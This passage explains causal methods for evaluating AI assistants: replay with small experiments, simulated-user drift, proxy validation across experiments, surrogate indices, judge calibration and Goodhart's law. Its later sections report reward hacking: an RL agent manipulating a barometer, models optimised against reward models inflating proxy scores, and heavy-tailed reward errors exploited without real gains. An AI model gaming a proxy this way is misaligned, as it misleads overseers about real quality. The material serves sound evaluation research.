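People can also affect one another through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to some users. Users whose algorithm hadn't changed also began to consume more recent content, because both algorithms were learning from the same data.

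Li, Wang and Wang prove that such sharing can make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose one algorithm always recommends whatever has done best so far, while another sometimes tries alternatives. On its own, the first can get stuck on a poor choice, and its losses keep growing in proportion to time. In a shared experiment, it learns from the second algorithm's trials without bearing the losses they cause, so it can outperform the second. If the company then gives the first algorithm to everyone, those trials stop. A warning sign is that overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets a larger share of users. An assistant that keeps learning from all customers' feedback could have the same problem.

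### Combining a small experiment with logs and replay

Because assigning models at random disrupts people's work, these experiments tend to be small. Jin and Syrgkanis examine what a small experiment can achieve in combination with two cheaper sources of data. Their design uses:

- a large log of cases in which users chose their own model;
- a small experiment in which a random draw chose the model;
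- replay, which means running each model again on stored prompts to see what it would have replied.

Let X be the prompt, U the user's unrecorded traits, A the model, R the reply and Y the outcome. The prompt may be related to all the other variables. The remaining arrows in the graph are

U → A → R → Y and U → Y.

The graph has no arrow from A to Y, so the model can affect the outcome only through its reply. It also has no arrow from U to R, so two users who send the same prompt to the same model get replies from the same distribution.

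Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, the choice of model is random.
2. Replay produces the replies that the model would give in real use, and the experiment includes replies like them.
3. The logs and the experiment measure the same outcome. Given the prompt, the reply and the user's traits, the outcome has the same distribution in the logs, in the experiment and after an intervention on the choice of model.
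4. Given the prompt and the model, the user's unrecorded traits are independent of the reply.
5. The prompts in the experiment come from the population that the evaluator cares about.

### Why the logs aren't needed

Let s(x, r) be the average outcome in the experiment when the prompt is x and the reply is r. The theorem states that

The expected outcome for input x when we assign model a, E(Y | X = x, do(A = a)), is the average of s(x, R) over the replies R that model a gives when replayed on x.

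Averaging this over prompts gives the model's overall value. The proof has four steps:

1. In the experiment, the draw makes the model independent of users' traits. The reply depends only on the prompt, the model and chance, so it is independent of those traits too, given the prompt. The people who receive a certain reply to a prompt are therefore typical of everyone who sends that prompt.
2. By the third assumption, s(x, r) is also the average outcome that reply r would bring if the company chose the model for everyone.
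3. Replay shows how often model a gives each reply, which provides the weights for averaging s(x, r).
4. Since the experiment's prompts are representative, averaging over them gives the model's value for the whole population.

Suppose every reply to a certain prompt is either step-by-step instructions or a short answer. On replay, Brief gives instructions 30% of the time and Detailed 80% of the time. Beginners succeed 50% of the time with instructions and 10% of the time with short answers, while experts succeed 90% of the time with either. These numbers produce the table's success rates for Brief and Detailed.

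In the experiment, half the people who receive each kind of reply are experts, so instructions succeed 70% of the time and short answers 50%. Brief's value is then 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%, and Detailed's is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, both of which are correct.

In the logs, 36% of the people who received instructions are experts, compared with 67% of those who received short answers. Instructions therefore succeed 65% of the time and short answers 63%, so the 20-point advantage of instructions looks like 2 points. Comparing people who sent the same prompt and received the same kind of reply doesn't remove the confounding, because beginners still chose the model that writes more instructions.

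The company could also estimate each model's value without replay, by averaging the success of the customers assigned to it. Replay makes better use of a small experiment, because a customer's success with instructions from Brief is also evidence about similar instructions from Detailed.

### Results for summaries and code

The logs can still reduce random error, and Jin and Syrgkanis tested how much they help. They used 48 news articles and 20 summarising systems, with one stored summary per system for each article. A judge model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of reader weighted these qualities differently. Each estimator learned to predict the resulting score from the text, then recommended a system for each new article. An estimator's regret is how much lower the recommended system's summary scored than the best available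 summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Estimator | 2,000 logged cases, 20 randomised labels | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

With 2,000 logged cases and 20 randomised labels, the log-only estimator had lower regret than the experiment-only one, despite the confounding. The experiment had only about one label for each of the 20 systems, so its random error did more harm than the bias in the logs. A bias that affects all the systems equally also does no harm, because a recommendation depends only on which system is best.

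The order reversed with 200 labels, but the difference was only 0.0007. The experiment-only estimator doesn't use the logs, yet with 20 labels its regret was 0.0170 in one setting and 0.0140 in the other. This suggests that differences of a few thousandths can arise by chance.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Jin and Syrgkanis tried a stricter outcome that rewarded only summaries that did very well on the qualities each type of reader cared about most. With this outcome, the experiment-only estimator had an average regret of 0.0376 over the four data sizes, compared with 0.0423 for the pooled estimator.

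The code experiment used stored patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 2,000 logged cases and 100 randomised labels. The outcome combined whether a patch fixed the problem with its size, how localised it was and how closely it kept to the issue. One estimator learned which features to use from logged patch statistics, then fitted the outcome using only the randomised labels. Compared with the better of the log-only and pooled estimators, its regret was 0.0039 lower when the outcome ignored whether the fix worked, but 0.0415 higher when the outcome gave this full weight. The patch statistics explained 35% of the variation in the outcome in the first case and 8% in the second, so they were a poor proxy for whether the code worked.

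The summaries, patches and test results were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis simulated both the logging and the randomisation. They sampled from the stored cases, choosing systems at random for the "experiment" and partly by user type for the "logs". The success of the log-only estimator therefore depends on how much confounding they built in, and real logs could be much more misleading. They recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised experiment.

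### Where the assumptions fail

Long conversations violate the fourth assumption. An expert and a beginner may start with the same question, but the expert's next message might include an error code. The assistant's later replies then depend on the user's expertise as well as the first prompt. Storing the whole conversation doesn't solve this, because a different model might have asked a different question and received a different answer. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their theorem to single replies from systems that keep no memory of the user.

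The graph is also wrong if one model's slower replies make customers give up, or if customers see the model's name and rate a famous one more generously. Replay also fails if the provider has updated the model since the experiment, or if the assistant searches the web and the pages have changed.

### Simulated users can change with the treatment

Testing a whole conversation requires someone to reply to the assistant, and evaluators increasingly use a language model to play the user. Each simulated user can try both versions of the assistant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the version can change who is being simulated, so these comparisons can be confounded even though they seem better than random assignment.

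In an example from Lin and colleagues, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical detail, the model may start playing a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. They call this user drift. In the text that language models learn from, people's traits influence which conversations they have, so a model infers unstated traits from everything in its prompt, including the treatment.

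Suppose simulated athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and inactive users rate any coach 8. If 80% of the users who meet the technical coach become athletes, its average rating is 6.4. If 30% of the users who meet the other coach become athletes, its average rating is 7.4. The other coach appears to be one point better, although neither type of user prefers it.

A real trial averages the outcome over the same distribution of traits in both groups, P(U | L), where L is the description of the person. A simulation averages over P(U | L, A = a), which may depend on the treatment a. Lin and colleagues show that

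true effect = observed difference − selection bias,

where the selection bias is the part of the difference that comes from the change in users. In the example, this is 1 − 1 = 0.

To detect drift, they use negative controls, questions about things the treatment shouldn't affect, such as the user's race or citizenship. They compare the distribution of answers under the two treatments using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If 40% of simulated users say they are Democrats under one treatment and 60% under the other, and the rest all give the same other answer, the distance is 0.2. Small samples produce some distance by chance. With 30 trials per treatment, a question that splits users evenly between two answers gives an average distance of about 0.1 even without drift.

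Lin and colleagues tested six models in a political survey and in conversations about books and films. In the survey, the treatment was a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority. In the conversations, the assistant was either positive or negative about the book or film. Across models and settings, the simulated users' traits that were supposed to stay fixed differed between treatments, though two of the models showed very little drift when discussing films.

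Some of the controls were imperfect. After reading a political statement, a real person might also change their answers about other policies, and after discussing a book, they might be more likely to say they had heard of it. Differences in race or citizenship are more convincing, because a short conversation can't change either.

Adding the same extra traits to the user's description under both treatments often reduced the drift. General traits such as income and region sometimes increased it at first. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome were better at reducing it. The estimated effects changed during the first few rounds and then stabilised. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the adjusted effects with those in real people, so the adjustment may have made the simulated groups more alike without making the estimate accurate.

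*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) had already reported a similar problem in simulated demand for 40 products. Changing the price also changed unstated features of the simulated customers and their circumstances. The resulting demand curves were implausible compared with those from a human experiment.

### Do realistic simulated users give accurate effects?

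People often check simulated users by comparing their answers with those of real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check also shows that simulated treatment effects are accurate. Using an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, they measured the error in the simulated answers and the error in the simulated treatment effects, both relative to the real data. The rank correlation between the two errors was only 0.10.

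Choosing prompts for realism could make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Giving the models examples of answers from similar respondents produced the most realistic answers, but increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error for environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the assistant more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user shifted an assistant's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical study with simulated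 patients, and the results correlated only weakly with those from the human participants.

Human data can correct some of these errors. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used an archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy. The models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and calibrating them to human outcomes closed the gap. This calibration assumes that the simulated response meets Prentice's criterion as a surrogate and that the relation between simulated and human responses stays the same. The company can't verify either assumption for a new kind of change without human outcomes, so it would still need to test the change on some real customers.

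## Comparing effects on proxy and outcome across many experiments

A randomised experiment that records both the judge's score and customers' success shows whether one change moved them together. Causal validity concerns a class of changes, so the most direct check is to run many such experiments. The evaluator plots each change as a point, with its effect on the proxy (Δ_M) on one axis and its effect on the outcome (Δ_Y) on the other. If the points lie close to a line, effects on the proxy predicted effects on the outcome well, at least for the changes tested.

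### Correlation across users and across changes

Suppose the common-cause model (Model A) holds for the company's customers, and the company has tested four changes. Each change shifts every customer's score or success by the same amount.

| Change | Correlation of score and success across customers | Effect on score | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier wording | 0.8 | +0.03 | 0 |
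| Plainer layout | 0.8 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Faster replies | 0.8 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Shorter helpline hours | 0.8 | 0 | −0.02 |

In every experiment, customers with higher scores succeed more often because their questions are easier. But the correlation between the two columns of effects is exactly zero. A company that used the score to choose among these changes would adopt the friendlier wording, which doesn't help customers succeed, and would see no reason to speed up its replies.

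The correlation between a proxy and an outcome across people can have the opposite sign to the correlation between treatment effects on them across experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more may also buy more, but making a page more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

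If the company had also tested several better help forms, each raising score and success together, the correlation across changes would be positive.

### Why the errors correlate

Nobody observes the true effects in the table. An experiment only estimates them, and the estimates for score and success come from the same customers. If the group with the new version happens to include more people with easy questions, its average score and success will both be too high, so a change that does nothing will seem to have raised both.

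Write each estimated effect as the true effect plus an error:

D_M = Δ_M + ε_M,  D_Y = Δ_Y + ε_Y.

Random assignment makes the errors average zero whatever the true effects are, so the covariance across experiments has only two parts:

Cov(D_M, D_Y) = Cov(Δ_M, Δ_Y) + Cov(ε_M, ε_Y).

Suppose each experiment has n customers, half with each version, and let C be the covariance of score and success across customers. The average score and average success of n/2 customers have covariance C/(n/2) = 2C/n. An estimated effect is the difference between two independent groups, so their covariances add up:

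Cov(D_M, D_Y) = Cov(Δ_M, Δ_Y) + 4C/n.

The number of experiments does not appear in the extra term. Running more experiments of the same size gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, while larger experiments reduce the bias. In Model A, C is 1, and the error variances are 4 × 1.25/n. If the company ran a great many experiments on changes like the four in the table, it would see these correlations between effects, although the true correlation is zero:

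| Customers per experiment | Observed correlation between effects |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

When the experiments are small, the plot mostly reproduces the 0.8 correlation across customers, which the evaluator was trying to avoid relying on.

Large companies have this problem too, because the effects they study are tiny. Bibaut and colleagues plotted the effects on a short-term and a long-term metric in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the fitted line was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

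### Removing the shared error

Sample splitting keeps correlated estimation errors from biasing the covariance between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome. The evaluator randomly divides the customers in each experiment into two halves, then estimates the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. Different customers produce the two errors, so the errors are independent and the covariance of the estimates equals the true covariance on average. Each estimate is less precise because it uses only half the data. A jackknife loses less precision by pairing each customer's data with an effect estimated from all the other customers in the experiment, but it takes a lot of computing.

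The alternative is to estimate C from the customers and subtract 4C/n. With 10,000 customers per experiment, the company would observe a covariance of about 0.0004, subtract 4 × 1/10,000 = 0.0004 and get about zero. This method assumes that C is the same in every experiment. At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues found that the method reduced the median absolute bias in the covariance by about 63%. They measured that bias against their own corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments, so the figure depends on that estimate being accurate.

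The evaluator subtracts the error variance from the variance of the proxy effects, then divides the corrected covariance by the result. This gives a slope that converts an effect on the proxy into a predicted effect on the outcome. The slope predicts the whole effect of a new change only if the change affects the outcome entirely through the proxy. If changes also have direct effects on the outcome, unrelated to their effects on the proxy, the slope predicts only the part that runs through the proxy.

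### Choosing among many proxies

Subtracting the error is right for measuring how well one proxy tracks the outcome, but it can backfire when a company wants to pick the best of dozens of candidates. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 candidate proxies for profit in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Even with a median of 2.25 million customers per group, only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects reflected real differences between the changes being tested.

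Provenzano's explanation compares two candidate proxies, A and B. Their true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8, and their error covariances are 1.0 and 0.4. The observed covariances therefore average 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error covariances gives the correct values, but it shrinks the gap to 0.2 without reducing the random variation from having a limited number of experiments. Ranking A above B as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

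In simulations matched to the Zalando data, the uncorrected correlation ranked 81.7% of proxy pairs correctly. Full subtraction lowered this to 73.0% or 64.3%, depending on how the result was scaled. Adjusting only for noise in the proxy's own effects did best, at 85.4%.

This happened because proxies that correlated with profit across customers also tended to have effects that tracked profit. The rank correlation between these two properties was 0.65. Among the 14 individual metrics from which Provenzano built the other candidates, it was 0.50, with an interval that included zero. With clickbait, the relationship would be reversed, and leaving the error in would favour the worst proxies. A company can check which case applies by splitting its samples. The best of the 69 candidates may still not be a valid proxy.

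Shared error also distorts tests of a chosen proxy. Provenzano ranked the proxies using half of the experiments, then compared the ranking with the profit from the changes each proxy would have approved in the other half. Ranking by the uncorrected correlation agreed with those profits at 0.562 when data from the same customers were used to approve changes and to measure profit, but at only 0.249 when the two steps used different customers.

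### The surrogate index

All this requires past experiments that ran long enough to measure the outcome. If the outcome takes years, there may be none. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine a short experiment with a separate set of records. The experiment contains the treatment and some short-term measures S, but not the outcome Y. The records contain S and Y, but not the treatment. Both also contain background characteristics X. The method has three steps:

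1. In the records, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures and background: μ(s, x) = E(Y | S = s, X = x). This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

With a linear model, this means multiplying the effect on each short-term measure by its regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that, in the company's records, customers' success after a year rises by 0.5 for each unit of score and falls by 0.3 for each repeat question in the first week. A new version that raises the score by 0.1 and repeat questions by 0.2 has a predicted effect of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.01, even though it would look like an improvement judged by the score alone.

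The method requires random assignment (or adequate adjustment for background) and two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to all the short-term measures together, which means that given S and X, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. Comparability means that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the records as in the experiment. The records must also cover the values of S and X that occur in the experiment. No test using only the two datasets can reject surrogacy or comparability, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

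Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment acts only through the short-term measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that it fails when the short-term and long-term outcomes share an unrecorded cause, and that ignoring this cause leads to overestimates. Model A is an extreme case, since the index would wrongly predict that polishing the replies raises success.

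Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Clickbait raises clicks but probably not the time people spend on the site, so an index that includes both is less likely to mislead than clicks alone. Athey and colleagues also bound the error when surrogacy fails. If the treatment shifts the expected outcome by at most c among people with the same S and X, and comparability holds, the estimate is wrong by at most c. Choosing c requires knowledge of the subject.

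### Predicting nine years of employment

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, a trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

They then pretended not to know the long-term results in Riverside. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in the Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego trials, ignoring who had received the training. The short-term measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

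| Quarters of data from Riverside | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, with a standard error of only 0.6. Assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly twice the true figure, because the benefit faded. Online companies often make a similar assumption. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

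The index did badly with only one to three quarters of data, and someone without the nine-year results would have had a narrow confidence interval around a wrong answer. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could test surrogacy directly, and they found that the treatment still strongly predicted the outcome after accounting for up to three quarters of measures. The test case was also fairly favourable, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average and the records came from trials of the same programme.

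Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. One possible entry is the index in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Evaluators of AI systems would need their own library, since an index for job training would not apply to chatbots.

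### Calibrating a judge

Causal Judge Evaluation, the method of Landesberg and Narayan, applies the surrogate index to language-model judges. The judge's score is the short-term measure, and a trusted but expensive label is the outcome. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Collect trusted labels for a small random share of one system's replies.
2. Learn to predict the label from the judge's score and the length of the reply.
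3. Have the judge score a new system's replies, convert the scores into predicted labels and average them.
4. Collect some trusted labels for the new system too, and check whether the predictions are right on average.

Step 2 makes its prediction in two stages. A flexible regression combines score and length into one number. Isotonic regression then finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as that number rises. Suppose three equally large groups of replies have combined values of 60, 70 and 80, and average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Isotonic regression predicts 0.5 for the first group and 0.65 for the other two. The average prediction equals the average label in the sample.

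Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5's ratings, which cost about 16 times as much, were the trusted labels. The five systems were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers.

Averaged over many sample sizes and labelling budgets, raw judge scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order. Calibration raised this to 91.8%, or 94.4% when it included length. With about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, accuracy reached 99%, at a cost of about $4 instead of $55 for labelling everything.

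Part of the ranking test was easy, because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system. Calibration made a bigger difference to the estimates of each system's quality, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual 95% confidence intervals around raw scores never contained the true average in 50 runs, whereas intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

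### Does the calibration carry over?

Step 4 replaces an assumption with a measurement. Let f(S, X) be the predicted label. For any new system,

average true label − average predicted label = E(Y − f(S, X)),

so the evaluator can estimate the bias from a sample of labelled replies. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. In their test, the calibration from the first Llama system carried over to three of the others. It failed for the unhelpful system, whose replies were worse than predicted by 0.31. That system still ranked last, but its estimated quality was far too high, and the method's rule in such cases is to recalibrate or to report no absolute figure.

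In another failure, GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs on a benchmark where tests determined whether the code worked, and its calibrated scores overestimated them by 0.065.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With 100 labels and prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, so the check would usually miss a bias of 0.02. That bias may be as large as the difference between two versions. Errors can also cancel out. A judge that overrates replies to experts by 0.1 and underrates replies to beginners by 0.1 will pass if the two groups are equally large, and its scores will mislead the company about both. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking subgroups and score ranges separately.

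Calibration can also fail when the share of good replies differs from that in the labelled sample. In a separate experiment on human preferences, about 51% of the test labels were positive. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on samples with 30% or 70% positive labels, the estimates were about 0.14 too low or too high, respectively. A simpler correction based on the judge's error rates stayed nearly unbiased, though it was much less precise when the sample matched the test set.

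### What calibration can repair

Calibration can correct a judge's scores if they are too high overall, fall only at the top of the scale, or are inflated by a recorded feature such as length, but it can't add information that the judge doesn't have. Two replies with the same score and length get the same prediction, even if only one solves the problem.

It also doesn't turn a correlation into a causal effect. In Model A, f(m) = 0.8m is a perfect calibration for the existing assistant. After the polishing that adds 1 to every score, predictions are too high by 0.8 on average. The check would catch this, and the company could fit a new line, 0.8(m − 1), to the polished replies. But it would need to measure success to do so, and again after the next change of style.

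The trusted labels also have to be accurate. In the Chatbot Arena test they came from another language model, so the results show that a cheap judge can predict an expensive judge's labels. The check can't detect a bias that both models share. The company's labels in steps 1 and 4 should record whether customers' problems were solved.

Past experiments can show how much error to expect in the judge's predictions before anyone labels the next system's replies. Suppose the company calibrates its judge and compares predicted with actual effects on success for 40 earlier changes. After it allows for sampling error, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.01. A predicted gain of 0.03 from a similar change is then probably real, but a predicted gain of 0.005 is weak evidence that customers will benefit.

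## Pushing the proxy up and measuring the outcome again

Past experiments show how well a score predicted the effects of earlier changes, but training the company's assistant to raise the score may produce changes of a different kind. To test whether a proxy can serve as a target, an evaluator has to raise it in steps and measure the outcome separately at each step.

### Selection and manipulation

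A company can get higher scores by selection (picking existing cases that score high) or by manipulation (changing a case so that it scores higher). In the common-cause model (Model A), these have very different effects on success.

Suppose the company wants to show a successful conversation on its website and picks the highest-scoring of 16 past ones. The highest of 16 independent Gaussian values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √1.25 = 1.12, so the chosen conversation scores about 1.97 above average. Its expected success is 0.8 × 1.97 = 1.58 above average, because high-scoring conversations tended to involve easy questions. Polishing a reply until its score rises by 1.97 does not make the conversation more successful.

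If the assistant writes 16 drafts for one customer and sends the highest-scoring one, every draft answers the same question. Easiness is therefore constant, and only the noise e varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| What the company does | Gain in score | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 16 past conversations | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Sends the best of 16 drafts for one question | 0.88 | 0 |
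| Polishes a reply to add 1.97 to its score | 1.97 | 0 |

A correlation therefore supports using a proxy to select among cases only if those cases vary in the same way as those used to measure the correlation. For choosing among drafts, the relevant correlation is the one among replies to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, it was much lower than the overall correlation.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

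The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the outcome plus noise, so picking high values also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
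- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relation no longer holds. For instance, an instrument may give readings that are too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes and changes the relation. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the metric for their own ends. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

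Confounding can fall under more than one of these headings. If the company overlooks a common cause but only selects among existing cases, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the resulting error as regressional or extremal. If the company instead raises the score directly, they call the error "metric manipulation", a type of causal failure.

An intervention can also change the common cause itself. Suppose a new help form makes every question equally easy, setting U = 2 for every customer. Average score and average success both rise by 2, but their correlation across customers falls from 0.8 to zero because only the independent noises still vary. So a fall in correlation doesn't always mean the intervention did harm.

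Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learning algorithms mistakenly manipulate a metric. A simulated dog decides whether to wear a coat for its walk. It can see a barometer that predicts the weather and can press a button that sets the barometer to "high". When the dog couldn't observe the actual air pressure, an algorithm called DQN learned in all ten training runs to press the button and then go out without a coat, while another algorithm, A2C, never did.

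Ashton suggests that DQN failed because it learns from a pool of old experiences, which mixes genuine barometer readings with ones DQN had set itself. An evaluator could make the same mistake by pooling labels from before and after a company started optimising its score.

### Optimising against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used models from the GPT-3 series to measure what happens as optimisation against a proxy continues. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, then optimised replies against each proxy and tracked the gold score as they did so.

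They optimised the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the replies. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

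best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Early measurements can therefore help predict where the outcome will start to fall, at least for best-of-n.

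Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

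These models are old, and the gold score is itself a proxy that may share the other reward models' biases. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Does confounding look like noise?

Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to behave much like regressional ones in their experiments. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

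This is a reasonable expectation for best-of-n. Among existing replies to a prompt, the longer ones tend to be more informative, so picking by length improves quality, though by less than the score suggests. Noise in the score causes the same shortfall. In Model A, success rises by 0.8 for each unit of score gained by selecting among past conversations. It would rise by the same amount if the score were success plus independent noise with a quarter of the variance of success, so a best-of-n curve can't distinguish Model A from a noisy score.

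Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write longer answers without adding information or improving them. A judge's consistent preference for length creates this problem. Random error that changes each time the judge scores a reply doesn't, because no reply can reliably benefit from it. Since training can change the length of replies without changing what used to make them longer, it isn't safe to expect that training a model to write longer replies will make them better.

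Comparing the two methods at the same proxy score gives some evidence about manipulation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning initially needed a larger increase in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, as it would if some of that increase came from manipulation that didn't raise the gold score. But its gold score eventually peaked higher than best-of-n's, so it was also making real improvements by the gold model's standard. Confounding alone can't explain why the gold score later fell, because manipulation in Model A leaves success unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, in which replies become unlike those the proxy was trained on.

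### Rare, large errors

A proxy can correlate almost perfectly with the outcome and still be a bad target if it sometimes makes very large errors. Suppose success has variance 1 and the judge's score equals success, except that one reply in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 20 to the score. This error has a variance of 0.04, so score and success correlate at 1/√1.04 = 0.98. If the company picks the highest-scoring reply from a batch, the averages are:

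| Replies in the batch | Score of the chosen reply | Success of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 14.2 | 1.6 |

In a batch of 10,000 replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase. If any do, the judge will choose one of them, although replies with the phrase are no better than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If the outcome and the errors are both Gaussian and independent, the correlation between proxy and outcome among top-scoring cases fades very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the outcome is bounded and the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common, that correlation becomes negative. A worse reply needs a larger error to reach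 the threshold, and with a power law, larger errors also tend to overshoot the threshold by more. In this case, as selection becomes stricter, the expected outcome rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give.

For power-law errors, they suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, may be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% without going below the threshold would require a correlation of 0.99995.

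Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point doesn't necessarily stop the proxy from rising without the outcome. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are frequent), a model can behave normally almost all the time and rarely produce a reply with an enormous score. Its average score can then be as high as we like while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero and the outcome doesn't improve. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the outcome, weakening the KL penalty does improve the outcome.

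Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, while greatly increasing KL divergence. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails, and that errors are probably not independent of the outcome in practice.

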